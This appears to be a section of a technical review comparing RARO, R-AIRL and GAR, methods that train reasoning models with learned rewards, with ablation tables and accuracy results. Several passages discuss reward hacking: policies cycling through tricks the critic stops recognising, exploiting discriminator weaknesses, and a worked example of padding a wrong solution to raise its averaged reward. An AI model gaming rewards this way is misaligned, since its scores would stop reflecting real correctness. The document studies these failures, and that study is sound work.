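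Answers to both tasks can in fact be checked. On DeepMath, the expert's answer is the same one a verifier would use, so the critic can recognise many correct answers by comparing them with it. These tests show how well a learned reward can replace a checking program, but they are weaker evidence about tasks where good answers can look completely different from one another.

### What went wrong without each part

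Cai and colleagues removed one part at a time and retrained the 1.5B model on DeepMath:

| Version | Accuracy | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Full RARO | 41.3% | Stable training |
| Separate models for policy and critic | 39.4% | Slightly lower accuracy |
| No tie option | 38.6% | Lower accuracy |
| Critic judges one answer at a time | 36.9% | Policy's reward varied widely |
| Critic doesn't reason | 35.9% | Critic always output "tie" |
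| No stored answers | 35.4% | Severe oscillation, then constant ties |

The standard error is about 2 points, so the benefit of sharing one model could be due to chance. Without written reasoning or stored answers, RARO did no better than fine-tuning, at 35.7%.

Training can get stuck with the critic always outputting "tie". A critic that can't identify the expert's answer at least 55% of the time earns the most reward this way. Every policy answer then earns 0.6, so the policy has nothing to learn from. The critic's sampled outputs also all earn the same reward, so GRPO gives the critic no signal to change.

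Even in successful training, the critic output "tie" about 70% of the time. The policy answered only 41.3% of test problems correctly, so the critic probably also output "tie" for many wrong answers, each of which earned the policy as much reward as a correct one.

The stored answers prevent cycling. Without them, the critic's reward began to swing severely after about 300 steps. Cai and colleagues suggest that the policy was rotating through a few tricks, returning to each one when the critic could no longer recognise it. Persistent negatives, a later addition to GAD, address the same problem but store only the most recent answers, whereas RARO keeps all of them.

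The exact values of the tie rewards mattered much less. Varying the critic's tie reward between 0.52 and 0.60, or the policy's between 0.2 and 0.6, changed validation accuracy by at most about 2 points.

### The oscillation that remained on poetry

With every component included, training was stable on Countdown and DeepMath but not on poetry. There, the 7B model's policy reward, critic reward and validation score all oscillated, although the validation score rose overall. Cai and colleagues reported the checkpoint with the best validation score, so the 25.0% in the table comes from a favourable point in the run.

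They leave open whether the oscillation was a fault or reflected real ambiguity, since several styles of poem can be equally good. The tie reward may also have contributed. On poetry, the critic earned 0.5 for answering "tie", the same as guessing earns on average, so it had no incentive to answer "tie" when it couldn't tell which poem was the expert's.

The critic was also a less useful judge of poems than of math answers. Letting it choose among 16 answers in a knockout tournament raised the 7B model's DeepMath accuracy from 57.8% to 68.4% but left the poetry win rate at 25.0%. In one example, the critic's reasoning about two poems is close to nonsense and describes the winner as having "a more static and inventive feeling".

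### R-AIRL: changing what the discriminator learns to recognise

When experts do supply their reasoning, a discriminator can judge each step. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar, 2025) introduces R-AIRL for this case. R-AIRL's discriminator scores individual tokens of the reasoning, and its logit for each token is the reward.

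Labeling all expert text positive and all policy text negative, the obvious choice, can teach the discriminator to judge style instead of quality, as in APO. For example, if only the policy writes numbered steps, a correct solution in numbered steps can score as badly as a wrong one.

R-AIRL labels a policy solution positive if its final answer matches the expert's and negative otherwise. It also makes corrupted copies of expert solutions and labels them negative. For grade-school mathematics, the corruptions are changing a number, flipping an arithmetic sign, or swapping the final answer with an earlier result. For multiple-choice questions, a ChatGPT model wrote plausible reasoning that led to wrong options.

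| Solution | Label by source | Label by answer agreement | With corrupted copies added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert's style, correct | Positive | Positive | Positive |
| Expert's style, wrong | No examples | No examples | Negative |
| Policy's style, correct | Negative | Positive | Positive |
| Policy's style, wrong | Negative | Negative | Negative |

If answer agreement alone determined the labels, every example in the expert's style would still be positive at the start of training, and the policy could raise its score by copying that style without getting more answers right. The corrupted copies prevent this.

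Fanconi and colleagues tested the labels with a 3B model on GSM8K, which contains grade-school math problems with human-written solutions. The reranking column shows how many points the model gained by choosing the highest-scoring of several sampled solutions.

| Labels | Accuracy after training | Gain from reranking |
|---|---|---|
| By source | 31% | +4 |
| Answer agreement | 56% | +8 |
| Also changed numbers | 58% | +10 |
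| Also swapped numbers | 56% | +15 |
| Also flipped signs | 56% | +18 |

Answer agreement accounted for nearly all of the improvement in training. The corruptions mainly made the discriminator better at choosing between finished solutions. With all of them in place, the reward's correlation with correctness was 0.54, up from 0.18 with source labels, and its correlation with format fell from 0.28 to 0.11.

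R-AIRL compares final answers with the expert's, which is very close to what a GSM8K verifier does, although Fanconi and colleagues describe the method as free of verifiers. It still depends on having a correct final answer for every training problem, but it adds a score that also works on new problems with no known answer.

### Sparse, interval and dense rewards

R-AIRL can train its discriminator on only the last token of a solution (sparse), on every 15th token (interval) or on every token (dense). A token without its own score gets the score of the next scored token. The method then averages the rewards over each solution, so GRPO receives a single number per solution even when the rewards are dense.

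These are the accuracies on GSM8K:

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on expert solutions | 70.1% | 66.6% | 76.6% |
| R-AIRL, sparse | 85.8% | 80.6% | 90.4% |
| R-AIRL, interval | 78.8% | 67.6% | 87.8% |
| R-AIRL, dense | 38.4% | 64.6% | 89.6% |
| Verifier | 89.0% | 83.3% | 91.6% |

The dense reward collapsed with Qwen2.5-7B but worked almost as well as the sparse one with Qwen3-4B, so dense rewards are risky but not always harmful. The table has no scores for the untrained models, so part of the sparse reward's lead could exist because fine-tuning on GSM8K's solutions made the models worse.

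Fanconi and colleagues also tested the three models on medical exam questions and on MMLU-Pro, which has difficult multiple-choice questions in many subjects. Across these two datasets and GSM8K, the sparse reward beat fine-tuning in seven of nine comparisons, and both losses were with Llama. Outside GSM8K, it won by less than 2 points, which is within the uncertainty of the scores.

They blame the dense reward's instability on noise, since a discriminator that scores every token has many more chances to make a mistake. Averaging the token scores may add another weakness. Suppose a correct and an incorrect solution are each 100 tokens long and share their first 80 tokens, which score 0.5 each. If the last 20 tokens score 3 each in the correct solution and −3 each in the incorrect one, the averages are 1.0 and −0.2. Adding 100 tokens of harmless restatement that score 2 each to the incorrect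 solution would raise its average to 0.9, close to the correct solution's 1.0. A sparse reward would give the two solutions 3 and −3 with or without the padding.

R-AIRL has three safeguards against instability:

- It stores the 50 most recent batches and trains the discriminator on a balanced mixture of them.
- It updates the discriminator three times for each policy update, after a warm-up of 250 steps.
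- It limits how large a token's reward can get.

The last of these safeguards made little difference in a test where the other two were always active. With a 3B Llama model, accuracy ranged from 52% to 58% under different limits and was 58% with no limit.

Discriminator accuracy is also hard to interpret on its own. A fall toward 50% can mean that the policy's solutions have become as good as the expert's or that the policy is exploiting the discriminator's weaknesses. Fanconi and colleagues treat this fall as a good sign only when the policy's accuracy on held-out problems rises. With denser rewards, they more often saw the learned reward improve without any lasting gain in the policy's accuracy.

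### Choosing solutions and finding mistakes

After training, the discriminator can rerank solutions. Picking the highest-scoring of 16 solutions beat a random pick in 26 of 27 combinations of model, dataset and reward type. The collapsed dense model gained the most, 17.4 points, but still reached only 55.7%, compared with 85.8% for the sparse model without reranking.

A fairer test compares reranking with majority voting, which needs no discriminator. For solutions from the fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on GSM8K, these were the gains over a random pick, using the sparse reward:

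| Method | 2 solutions | 16 solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | +0.3 | +15.6 |
| Highest reward | +6.0 | +11.3 |
| Majority vote weighted by reward | +6.0 | +16.4 |

The learned reward helps most when there are too few solutions for a vote. With 16, it adds less than a point to voting.

To test whether the rewards could locate mistakes, Fanconi and colleagues changed one number or operator in correct GSM8K solutions and looked for the sharpest drop in reward from one token to the next. The highest score came from an interval reward, which dropped within 7 tokens of the change in 86.1% of cases. Chance would give 56%, because an interval reward changes only every 15 tokens. The dense rewards beat chance by a wider margin, locating the change to within one token in 48% to 66% of cases, compared with about 12% by chance.

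The discriminators had trained on the same kinds of corruption, so this test doesn't measure how well they find mistakes that a model makes naturally. The dense Qwen2.5-7B discriminator found the exact place of the corruption 48% of the time, yet the policy trained with it had collapsed. This shows that a reward can contain useful information about individual steps and still be a poor training signal.

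### Generative Adversarial Reasoner: adding step scores to exact matching

Liu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Adversarial Reasoner*, keep the usual check of the final answer and add a discriminator to it. Their method, GAR, cuts the working into slices of about 320 tokens, and the discriminator judges whether each slice is sound. With $n$ slices, the policy's reward is

$$R = m + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i$$

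where $m$ is 1 if the final answer is correct and $s_i$ is 1 if the $i$-th slice is judged sound. Both are otherwise 0. A correct answer with 8 of 10 sound slices earns 1.8, and a wrong answer with 9 of 10 earns 0.9. The slice scores average at most 1, so a wrong answer can never earn more than a correct one, however badly the discriminator is fooled. When every answer in a group is wrong, exact matching gives GRPO nothing to work with, but the slice scores can still favour the better attempts.

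The discriminator first learns from another model's judgements of reasoning slices. During joint training, it receives one reward for distinguishing slices of reference reasoning from the policy's, which trains it to recognize a slice's source. It receives another when its slice scores agree with whether the final answer was correct. This second reward is closer to measuring quality, but it is noisy because a wrong solution can contain many sound steps.

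Liu and colleagues measured what each part contributed on the 2024 AIME, a difficult mathematics competition:

| Training of a 7B model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 54.0% |
| Exact matching only | 56.3% |
| With an untuned critic | 56.7% |
| With a fixed GAR discriminator | 58.6% |
| Discriminator trained on answer correctness | 59.4% |
| Discriminator trained on source | 60.2% |
| Discriminator trained on both | 61.3% |

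The paper emphasises the total gain of 7.3 points. The discriminator contributed 5.0 of these points, the improvement over exact matching, and 2.7 of those 5.0 points came from updating it during training. An 8B Llama model improved from 43.7% to 53.7%. This AIME has only 30 problems, so even an average over many runs is weak evidence of performance on other problems. The gains on six other mathematics benchmarks ranged from 0.5 to 6.5 points.

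Source recognition did better in GAR than in R-AIRL, where it produced the worst policy. GAR's discriminator had already learned to judge soundness, and exact matching would have limited the damage if it had started judging style instead. Liu and colleagues also used source recognition to teach style deliberately. They trained a discriminator to tell the reasoning of Google's Gemini from that of DeepSeek's model, then used it to train a policy. Human experts could tell the policy's reasoning from Gemini's 82.3% of the time before training and 55.9% afterwards, which is close to chance.

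GAR also worked best with scoring that was neither very sparse nor very dense. Accuracy was 57.4% with slices of 160 tokens, 61.3–61.5% with 320 to 560 tokens, and 56.5% with 1,120. Short slices often contain no clear mistake, while very long ones nearly always do, so in both cases most slices get the same label and the discriminator learns little. Like R-AIRL, GAR averages its scores over the whole solution, which Liu and colleagues list as a limitation because it makes it harder to tell which step deserves the credit.

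### What ties each reward to correctness

| Method | Examples needed | Link to correctness | Policy sizes tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| RARO | Expert answers | The critic reasons about which of two answers is right | 1.5B, 3B, 7B |
| R-AIRL | Expert working and answers | Agreement with the expert's answer decides the discriminator's labels | 3B to 8B |
| GAR | Reference working and correct answers | Exact matching is part of the policy's own reward | 7B, 8B |

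GAR has the strongest link because its check applies directly to the policy. In R-AIRL, the check applies only to the labels, and the policy trains on the reward the discriminator learns from them. The dense reward's collapse on GSM8K shows that correct labels aren't enough to keep a learned reward accurate while a policy optimises it.

RARO depends on the critic's judgment, which can fail if the critic is weak, as the constant ties showed. But it is the only one of the three that has been tried on a task with no correct answer. GAR can also do without the final answer. A version that stopped after three slices and used only the discriminator's scores reached 57.7% on the AIME in 6 hours of training, compared with 56.3% in 16 hours for exact matching. That test was still in mathematics, where a sound step is much easier to define than a good line of poetry.
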